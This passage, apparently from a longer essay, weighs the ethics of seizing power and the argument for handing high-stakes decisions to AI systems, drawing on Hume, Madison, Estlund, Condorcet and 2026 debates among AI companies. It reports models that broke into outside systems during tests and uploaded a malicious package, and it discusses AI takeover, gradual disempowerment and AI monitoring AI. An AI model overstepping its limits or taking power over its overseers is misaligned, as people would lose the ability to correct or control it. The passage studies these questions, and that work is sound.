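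Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the seizures of power that people contemplate would do good, and that a clear-headed person judges 95% of the good ones to be good but also mistakes 5% of the bad ones for good. When a seizure seems good to her, it will be good about 68% of the time. If self-serving bias instead makes 60% of the bad ones seem good, that figure drops to about 15%. The benefit of a good seizure would then have to be nearly six times the harm of a bad one to justify going ahead, which is a demanding condition when the harm may be permanent.

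Coups give some idea of the real odds, although many plotters are not sincere. Wright, Geddes and colleagues found that coups occasionally lead to democracy but more often start new dictatorships and bring more human rights violations. In Guinea, for example, Captain Moussa Dadis Camara took power in December 2008 and promised elections in which he would not stand. The next September, when he seemed about to break that promise, security forces killed scores of protesters. *Are coups good for democracy?*, by the same researchers, notes that a coup may also replace a dictator but leave his regime in place, as in Nigeria in 1975.

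Marinov and Goemans give a more hopeful account in *Coups and Democracy* (2013). Before 1991, the vast majority of successful coups installed lasting rulers, but most coups since then have led to competitive elections. Recent coups may have turned out less well than this suggests, because incumbents can use elections to entrench themselves, according to a 2016 article on Oxford University Press's blog. Marinov and Goemans credit international pressure for the change, since the countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold elections after a coup. If they are right, the results improved because of outside pressure and not because coup leaders were better. That pressure wouldn't work on somebody who seized transformative power, because they wouldn't need anyone's aid.

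Yudkowsky's rule does harm when seizing power really is the right thing to do. In 1974, young officers overthrew the dictatorship that had ruled Portugal for over forty years, and the country held free elections a year later. If the officers had followed a strict version of the rule, the dictatorship would have lasted longer. A narrower rule could allow people to remove a tyrant as long as they don't take his place, but Camara's promise in Guinea suggests how easily someone could abuse it. Yudkowsky accepts that a cautious person will sometimes pass up an act that would have done good. He also admits that refusing to consider hard cases because no human could be certain of the facts seems to him like a dodge.

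The loss may be smaller than it looks. LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* gives the example of a priest who hears a man confess that he is planning a murder. The priest might save a life by breaking his vow of silence, but he knows about the plan only because the man expected him to keep that vow. If priests made exceptions for murder, nobody planning one would confess. Similarly, a government gives a general command of the army only because it expects her not to march on the capital. If generals were known to make exceptions for good causes, governments would keep them weak or watch them constantly, and a well-meaning general would seldom get the chance to march.

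It is less clear that the rule is stable. The person applying it has the same biases that made it necessary, and she can decide that what she is doing is not really seizing power. Roman law forbade a general to bring his army into Italy. When Julius Caesar did so in 49 BC, he said that he was protecting the tribunes and freeing the people from a faction. The law didn't stop him, but everybody could see that he had broken it because it depended on where his army was, not on his intentions. A private rule against wrongly seizing power would have given them no such warning. The rule also doesn't help with people who come to power honestly and then refuse to leave, unless they extend it to keeping power.

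Much depends on the direction of a person's bias. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who overestimate how much their gains harm others, and so refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. They would need the opposite rule, that the ends don't prohibit the means. Some humans are a little like this. A conscientious person who turns down high office because she doubts her motives may leave it to someone without such doubts.

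Yudkowsky exempts well-designed AI systems from the rule because he thinks corruption by power is a specific biological adaptation, which such systems would no more have than blood. This follows only if his evolutionary explanation is correct. If people behave worse in power mainly because nobody can punish them any longer, any agent that behaved well only because others could stop it would have the same problem, whether or not it evolved.

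### Rulers who see through their own values

Deep self-knowledge might even make a ruler worse. Carlsmith discusses this worry in *On the abolition of man*, an essay about C. S. Lewis's book *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis imagined a generation that understood human nature so completely that it could decide what all later generations would value. In practice, a few hundred people, whom he called the conditioners, would decide.

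Earlier teachers also tried to shape the young, but Lewis thought they were passing on a morality that bound them too. In his example, a Roman father tells his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If the father believes it, he is sharing what he takes to be the truth. If he only thinks it useful for his son to believe it, he is treating the boy as a poultry-keeper treats chickens. The conditioners would all be in the second position. They would know how to produce a conscience, and would regard their own as one more product of natural causes. They couldn't appeal to their sense of duty to decide whether to preserve the sense of duty, because it was the thing being judged. Lewis expected them to fall back on motives that had never rested on any claim to authority, chiefly their own pleasure.

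If Lewis was right, a ruler who completely understood where her values came from might stop acting on them or replace them, which would undermine the first and fourth premises. Carlsmith takes the worry seriously because he thinks AI could soon put some people in roughly the conditioners' position. He also grants that losing sight of objective moral truths would be terrible if they exist, but he rejects most of Lewis's argument.

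He first objects that even if the conditioners would be tyrants without an objective morality, this would not show that one exists. A ruler who pretended to believe in one wouldn't free anybody, and her false claim to authority would make her tyranny harder to notice.

Carlsmith also thinks people can understand the natural causes of their values without ceasing to hold them. If we could make ourselves love cruelty instead of joy, we would refuse, because we don't want a world full of cruelty. Lewis would say that we can't use our love of joy to judge whether to keep it. Carlsmith answers that we have no other standpoint from which to judge, and that it isn't confused to use this one. Many people who don't believe in objective values love their children and keep their promises, so Lewis's prediction fails, at least in ordinary life.

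Influencing what future people value isn't always tyranny either. Carlsmith imagines someone who can bring into existence either Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy and will be glad to be alive. Choosing Bob doesn't enslave him, because he makes his own choices from his own motives as much as anyone whose character came from chance. Breaking into Alice's house and rewriting her mind while she slept would be different. Carlsmith admits that this distinction doesn't resolve everything, since small children have no settled values for their parents to respect, and parents have to shape them somehow. He thinks that consent, understanding and the freedom to walk away matter, and that they would matter just as much if there were moral truths, so even a ruler who knew those truths ought not to force them into people's brains.

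None of this makes the conditioners safe. Carlsmith's example is a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all devoted to his regime. His reply to Lewis works best for a ruler who decides calmly and by the values she endorses, and the weak-willed official might not decide that way. If the thought of the mills kept her awake and she had the means to remove her guilt, she might do so one night just to sleep, while still believing that the children should be at school.

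## Limiting power, sharing it or giving it to AI systems

In Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks who is fit to rule. Other political thinkers have assumed that nobody can reliably identify such a person, and asked how to govern a country whose rulers may be weak, mistaken or dishonest.

### Planning for bad rulers

In a 1741 essay on the British Parliament, David Hume wrote that people designing a constitution should follow the maxim that "every man must be supposed a knave", meaning someone who acts only for private gain. He didn't think most people were knaves, and found it odd that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. He explained this by arguing that people behave worse in groups. A man who cheats for himself loses his neighbours' good opinion, but one who cheats for his party keeps the good opinion of its members and soon stops caring about anyone else's. An assembly also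 decides by majority, so the whole body will act selfishly once most of its members do. Hume's maxim therefore counts against giving unchecked power to a committee as well as to a monarch.

Treating people as knaves can make them behave worse. When six day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late, about twice as many parents came late, perhaps because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1997 that a constitution designed for knaves can likewise drive out public spirit. With transformative power, however, too little suspicion could do far more harm than too much, because people may never get another chance to stop a bad ruler.

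James Madison, who helped to draft the United States Constitution, wrote in *Federalist* 51 (1788) that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Since they aren't, a government has to be able to control both the people and itself. Madison relied mainly on elections to control the government, but he also wanted "auxiliary precautions". Each branch should have the legal means to resist the others, and its members should have personal reasons to do so. A senator who cares little about liberty may still block a president who overreaches, in order to protect his own power.

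This works only if each branch has some power to lose. In *Federalist* 48, Madison warned against relying on limits that exist only on paper, which he called "parchment barriers". Ball (2026) quoted that passage in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the post that launched an OpenAI blog on how free societies should adapt to AI. If Amodei is right that machines could replace the soldiers who now restrain governments by refusing orders, constitutional limits will depend more on their written text.

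Karl Popper made the tradition's assumption explicit in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He blamed Plato for the question "Who should rule?" and wanted to ask instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed, not because he thought majorities were wise. One advantage of Popper's question is that people can answer it without measuring a candidate's character. But his answer works best for damage that the next government can repair. Voters could dismiss the official who sent fourteen-year-olds to the mills, but they couldn't give the children their schooling back. For irreversible decisions, a country also needs limits on what any government may do.

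### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best doesn't put someone in charge, and he calls the mistake of thinking it does the expert/boss fallacy. Even if a ruler never made mistakes, she would still have to explain why anyone had to obey her. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund asks. A dietician, for example, may know exactly what I should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to decide what I eat.

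He grants that some people know more than others about what a government ought to do. But he thinks that nobody may rule others by force without a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are. This prevents the fanatic from ruling his opponents on the strength of his own insight only if they count as reasonable, so he could get around it if he were allowed to declare them unreasonable.

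Estlund thinks accuracy matters. Tossing a coin would be fair, but nobody thinks governments should make decisions that way, and in his view democracy has authority partly because it tends to do better than chance. He also accepts that people can acquire authority without anyone's consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who tells passengers to help the injured may have a right to their obedience, because it would be wrong of them to refuse. A ruler facing a national emergency might claim the same right. But it is fairly obvious who should give orders after a plane crash, and the flight attendant's authority ends when everyone is safe.

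### What a majority can correct

Sharing power can improve decisions as well as prevent abuses. The French mathematician Condorcet showed how in 1785. Suppose five judges vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least three judges are, which has a probability of 10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵, or about 84%. With 25 judges, it is about 98%. But if the judges share all their errors, perhaps because they rely on the same report, the majority is right only as often as a single judge, 70% of the time.

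Moral errors may be worse than this, because a whole society can hold the same false belief, as Williams thinks nearly every past society did. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of questions. On the other fifth, their society has taught them all something false, and each is right only 30% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall.

| Judges | Majority right on ordinary questions | Majority right where society is mistaken | Overall |
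|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% | 79% |
| 25 | over 99% | 2% | 80% |

More judges make the society's own mistakes almost certain to win, and no number of them can raise the total much above 80%.

Including people whom the mistake harms helps more. Suppose that two of the five judges come from labourers' families and are right 80% of the time about labourers' children, while the other three are right 30% of the time. The majority is then right about 49% of the time, compared with 16% if all five are right 30% of the time. Under Madison's constitution, enslaved people held none of the offices that were supposed to check one another, and Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808.

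The other two failings are easier to correct. Mill owners who want a bad order signed would have to wear down three officials instead of one, and an elected council would probably include someone who knew what the families wanted. But Hume's point about parties still applies. If the mill owners fund the party all five officials belong to, the five may give in together.

The best voting rule depends on whether it would be worse to approve a bad proposal or reject a good one. If all five judges must approve an irreversible act, and each independently approves 30% of bad proposals and 70% of good ones, only about 0.2% of bad proposals will pass, but only 17% of good ones will. Rejecting most good proposals is sensible when the aim is to avoid a permanent disaster, but terrible when the proposal is to abolish slavery.

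### The case for handoff

When a whole society shares an error, some writers would give the decisions it affects to a mind that doesn't share it. Deliberately passing high-stakes decisions from humans to AI systems is called handoff. In a June 2026 guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog argues for handing most such decisions to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and change their minds in response to good arguments.

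The blogger thinks AI systems could in principle be as virtuous as anyone likes, because engineers can aim directly at compassion and honesty, whereas evolution shaped humans without regard for morality. AI systems could also be far more intelligent than people, which would help with problems such as dividing up resources in space or stopping small groups from threatening whole civilisations. And they could decide quickly enough to keep up with very rapid technological change.

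If there are moral truths, these systems would try to find them and act on them. If there are none, they would follow the decisions of an imagined parliament of moral theories, with seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept each theory after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that this compromise would be worth less than a tenth of the best possible world, and that a future left to humans would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise, or under 1% of what is possible. Because of these guesses, the blogger thinks it riskier to keep humans in charge than to replace them.

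The essay is not a proposal to put today's systems in charge. Bentham's Bulldog wants people to check six things first:

1. The systems are aligned, meaning that they aren't secretly pursuing other goals.
2. They are better at philosophy than the best humans, and sometimes reach moral views that people don't hold.
3. They are willing to revise their values and don't want to lock them in.
4. Their preferences are coherent and change only for good reasons.
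5. They are intelligent enough for the decisions they would make.
6. They have made good decisions when less was at stake, for instance by running a company, and have then spent a period advising humans on bigger ones.

### Would the machines be more virtuous?

Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI systems are already nicer, friendlier and more reflective than people. If Anthropic's Claude were coherent enough to be president, the blogger would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. But most of the evidence for this is how AI systems answer questions while people can still retrain them or switch them off. Those answers may not show how the systems would act if they held power, which is the King Lear problem.

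In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the open internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal these actions, but judged that the models had behaved recklessly because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

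A person who sincerely believed she was in a simulation might have done the same. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into released versions. But they had evidence that the belief was false, and a careful agent would have stopped to check. The incidents also complicate the first condition. Bentham's Bulldog would look for good behaviour in important situations where the systems could misbehave. Testing this in a real situation is dangerous, but in a staged one a system may realise that nothing is at stake. These models instead mistook a real situation for a staged one.

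Anthropic also had trouble finding out what its models had done. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company first used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts, but the agents missed the fourth incident. A broader search of 481 million transcripts found no others. Anthropic has since signed an agreement giving METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

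Some people working on alignment doubt that anyone is close to meeting the first condition. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, wrote that the company still lacks a plan for aligning superintelligent systems, and that it is unclear whether its work is leading to one. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks said that concern generally rises with seniority, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

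The blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepts that people shouldn't hand power to AI systems before solving alignment, unless the alternative is worse, but doesn't consider this an objection to doing so in principle. The blogger remarks that in 500 years we will either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead. This argument is persuasive only if the systems could have taken over by then but did not.

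In a 2022 paper on what he called the new control problem, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argued that all three ways of building a moral machine are dangerous. Engineers could give it moral rules without any human-like understanding of them, but it might apply the rules in inhumane ways. They could give it a human-like moral psychology, but it would probably repeat human failures, and might be a conscious being with a will of its own and a claim to rights. Or they could build a "better-human" machine, which understands morality somewhat as people do but corrects for various sources of human error. Bentham's Bulldog wants something close to this third kind, but Arvan thinks that removing some errors might magnify others.

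In *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes that he ought to turn Jim in, but his will fails, and that saves them both. If someone had cured Huck's weakness without changing his belief, he would have handed Jim to the slave-catchers. Engineers could avoid this by correcting every source of error at once, but they would need a complete list, and they are least likely to list the errors that everyone around them shares.

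Arvan thinks humans and human-like machines could live together fairly only under what Hume and later John Rawls described as the circumstances of justice, which include a rough balance of power. He expects this to be very hard to achieve. If he is right, people would need checks and balances between themselves and the machines even if the machines were no worse than people.

### Would they be wiser, and would anyone know?

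Much of the case for giving power to AI systems depends on whether intelligence carries over to ethics. AI systems have become extremely good at mathematics, where people can check a proof they could never have found. Nobody can check an answer in population ethics in a comparable way. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI system is better at philosophy than the best of them. But the blogger also wants the systems to settle questions philosophers disagree on, and to recommend things most people would find bizarre. Readers commenting on the essay in Forethought's newsletter raised this objection, one by posting an AI-generated critique.

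This difficulty may be possible to overcome, because people often recognise a good moral argument that they couldn't have thought of themselves, which is how reformers win converts. But bad arguments can also convince people, and Dai's worry about persuasive mistakes becomes more serious as the arguer gets cleverer.

Another reader asked why an AI system aligned with human values would endorse a morality that conflicts with them. A system that did would look misaligned to the people who built it. Bentham's Bulldog proposes directing AI systems at whatever is objectively best, and asking them whether anything is. The blogger adds that if you would want something after learning more, you already have a reason to want it, just as you have a reason not to drink poison that you mistake for water. The comparison isn't exact, because learning about the poison changes how you pursue your aim of staying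 alive, but moral reflection might change the aim itself.

Even if there are no moral truths, a fair compromise requires information about what billions of people value. One reader who had voted for Brexit complained that other people keep explaining that vote and always get the reasons wrong. The surveys of politicians suggest the complaint is reasonable. An AI system could be used to interview far more people, and for longer, than any politician could. But Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to it too, so it would need assumptions about when people's words and actions reflect their values.

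Bentham's Bulldog also rejects the compromise of letting AI systems advise while humans keep a veto, arguing that giving an amateur a veto over the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen's moves wouldn't improve his play. But a bad chess move can lose only one game. Suppose that 95% of an AI system's plans are good and 5% are disastrous, and that humans judge them poorly, blocking 30% of the good plans and 70% of the disastrous ones. They would block about eight good plans for every disaster. The veto is still worth having if a disaster does more than about eight times as much harm as a good plan does good. When one bad plan could end everything, even an amateur's veto may be valuable if the amateur can understand the plan.

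The argument from speed is the weakest of the three. Some emergencies, such as an automated cyberattack, may leave humans no time to decide. But most of the time pressure would come from AI development itself, which people could slow down, at least if rival companies and countries agreed to do the same. Where they can't, speed is a reason to hand particular emergency decisions to AI systems, with a review afterwards, but not decisions that can wait, such as how to use distant galaxies.

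### Who would lose their vote?

Estlund's question applies to wise machines as well as wise people. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog doubts that the loss of human control would be a serious wrong, noting that we already hand decisions to elected representatives and that few people object to denying children the vote. Another of the blogger's replies is that democracy may be valuable only because it produces good decisions, in which case a better decision maker should replace it. The blogger also suggests a bargain in which humans control the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe.

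The comparison with representatives leaves out what Popper cared about most, that voters can dismiss them. Bentham's Bulldog would like people to be able to take power back through a legal process like a constitutional convention, at least if the handoff happens early. But if AI systems ran the police, the courts and the power stations, nobody could force them to follow that process, so they would hand back control only if they chose to. Children, in the other comparison, lose their say for only a few years, and the adults who care for them can remember being children.

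The blogger's most original reply is that if digital minds come to vastly outnumber humans, keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise almost everyone. Giving those minds the vote would follow the liberal tradition of extending rights to people whom earlier generations excluded, and power would pass to them by ordinary majority rule. Estlund's objection has much less force against this version of handoff, because the new rulers would be fellow citizens.

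But companies and states could copy digital minds. A firm that ran ten million of them in a country of five million people could win every election there, if it had designed them to vote its way. One reader called this capture and said it could happen at any time after a handoff, since someone might always gain control of the machines' minds. Bentham's Bulldog replied that systems under a corporation's control wouldn't be virtuous, so they aren't the kind the essay recommends. This reply defends the ideal case without making it more likely.

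As safeguards, the essay proposes that governments restrict who may build such systems, or act on a plan only when the leading models from several companies agree on it. Condorcet's arithmetic also applies to this kind of agreement. If three models each approve 10% of bad plans, and their errors are independent, all three will approve only one bad plan in a thousand. If the companies train them on similar text with similar methods, their errors could overlap so much that all three approve close to one in ten.

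Some people might not mind losing political power if they kept control of their own lives. A reader pointed out that most people have almost no political power now, and might live more freely under a benevolent emperor. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, gives a reason for caution in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). He calls agency the capacity that lets people set and pursue everything else they value. People who were free only because a ruler allowed it could not defend that freedom if the ruler changed its mind.

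### Expecting a machine to choose as you would

People might still agree to a handoff but be wrong about what they were agreeing to. In an experiment first released in 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked participants to make choices involving risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. Participants then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a human user's behalf in the same situations, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the participants' own choices than to the model's.

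Everyone shared part of the error, because people expected the model to behave like a typical human. But participants also projected their own preferences onto it, so those who made different choices for themselves expected it to make different choices. They projected about as much onto the model as onto other people, though they predicted other people far more accurately. Participants with more experience of AI projected about as much as the others and were no more accurate.

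He and colleagues describe the mistake with a formula. If *a* is what someone would choose, *m* is the average person's ideal choice and *b* is how far the AI system departs from that average, the system chooses *m* + *b*, but she expects

*ρa* + (1 − *ρ*)*m* + *rb*,

where *ρ* is how much she projects herself and *r* is the share of the system's departure that she anticipates. Someone with accurate expectations has *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1.

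A better AI system can therefore leave people worse off. Suppose a user with average preferences anticipates half of the system's departure. In the model, losses grow with the square of the departure, so she expects a quarter of the true loss. She would lose 1 point by deciding for herself without studying the problem, and 5 by delegating. She expects to lose 1.25 by delegating, so she decides for herself and loses 1. Engineers then improve the system until she would lose 3 by delegating. Now she expects to lose 0.75, so she delegates and loses 3.

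GPT-4o is old by late-2026 standards, and newer systems may behave more as people expect. He and his colleagues think self-projection is more likely to last, because people who want different things can't all be right about what answer a system will give. This affects one route to handoff that Bentham's Bulldog describes, in which rival groups agree to let AI systems decide because each thinks its own view will win. If a mill owner and a labourer who want opposite outcomes both agreed for that reason, at least one of them would be wrong.

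### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies began to argue in public about handing power to AI systems. Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's strategic futures team, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the main force in society. He said people in the industry considered this inevitable, though he did not claim they all considered it good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said he despised the idea.

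Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". The Straits Times article *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

Three days later, the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) said these remarks were aimed at a view common inside Anthropic. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report also listed past statements by Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical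 cases", and that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decided worse.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post that NDTV Profit reproduced, he wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts the claim, but thinks that even if it is true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he often favours automation.

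Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, called support for handoff a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Axios report about employees and Amodei's denial could both be accurate, because staff can hold a view that their chief executive rejects. All the executives had commercial reasons to reassure a worried public.

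Amodei's argument matters whatever his private opinion is. It is essentially Estlund's argument that a ruler doesn't gain the right to rule just because it may decide better. It works against an AI system that takes power or receives it from a company, but less clearly works "word for word" if voters choose the handoff themselves. John Stuart Mill held that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. An irreversible vote for AI government seems open to the same objection, and it would also bind people who weren't yet born. Amodei's argument also applies less neatly to Bentham's Bulldog's digital citizens, who would govern as a majority and not as an autocrat.

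The distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful but hard to apply. Supporters of automation argue that once driverless cars are safer, it makes sense for humans to drive much less. Passengers still choose the destination, and a city can count the accidents and withdraw the cars. A program that decides who gets welfare benefits is also doing a task, but it has to balance quick payments against wrongful rejections, which is a political choice.

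AI systems could end up governing if people gave them enough tasks, even if no one decided to hand over power. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on his lecture, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do almost everything better than its human competitors. If human managers only slow it down, the owners have a strong incentive to stop managing, and so do the owners of every rival firm. Researchers call this kind of drift gradual disempowerment. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes the fear that people would end up as thoughtless "approvers" of decisions they no longer understood. They would keep their legal authority, but it would not restrain the AI systems in practice.

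Ball thinks people who share the silent consensus have overestimated how quickly this will happen, and points out that employment has held up better than they would once have predicted. He accepts he could be wrong. Amodei wants limits on how autonomously AI systems build their successors, but hasn't said where those limits should be. Anthropic reported in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

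In thezvi's view, the companies know that people don't want a handoff to AI systems but have no better plan, and the only less bad alternative is not to build superintelligent systems. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak has proposed using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, so that humans stay in control and trustworthy systems stay ahead of dangerous ones. This would still require a cap on the speed of progress, and thezvi notes that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.
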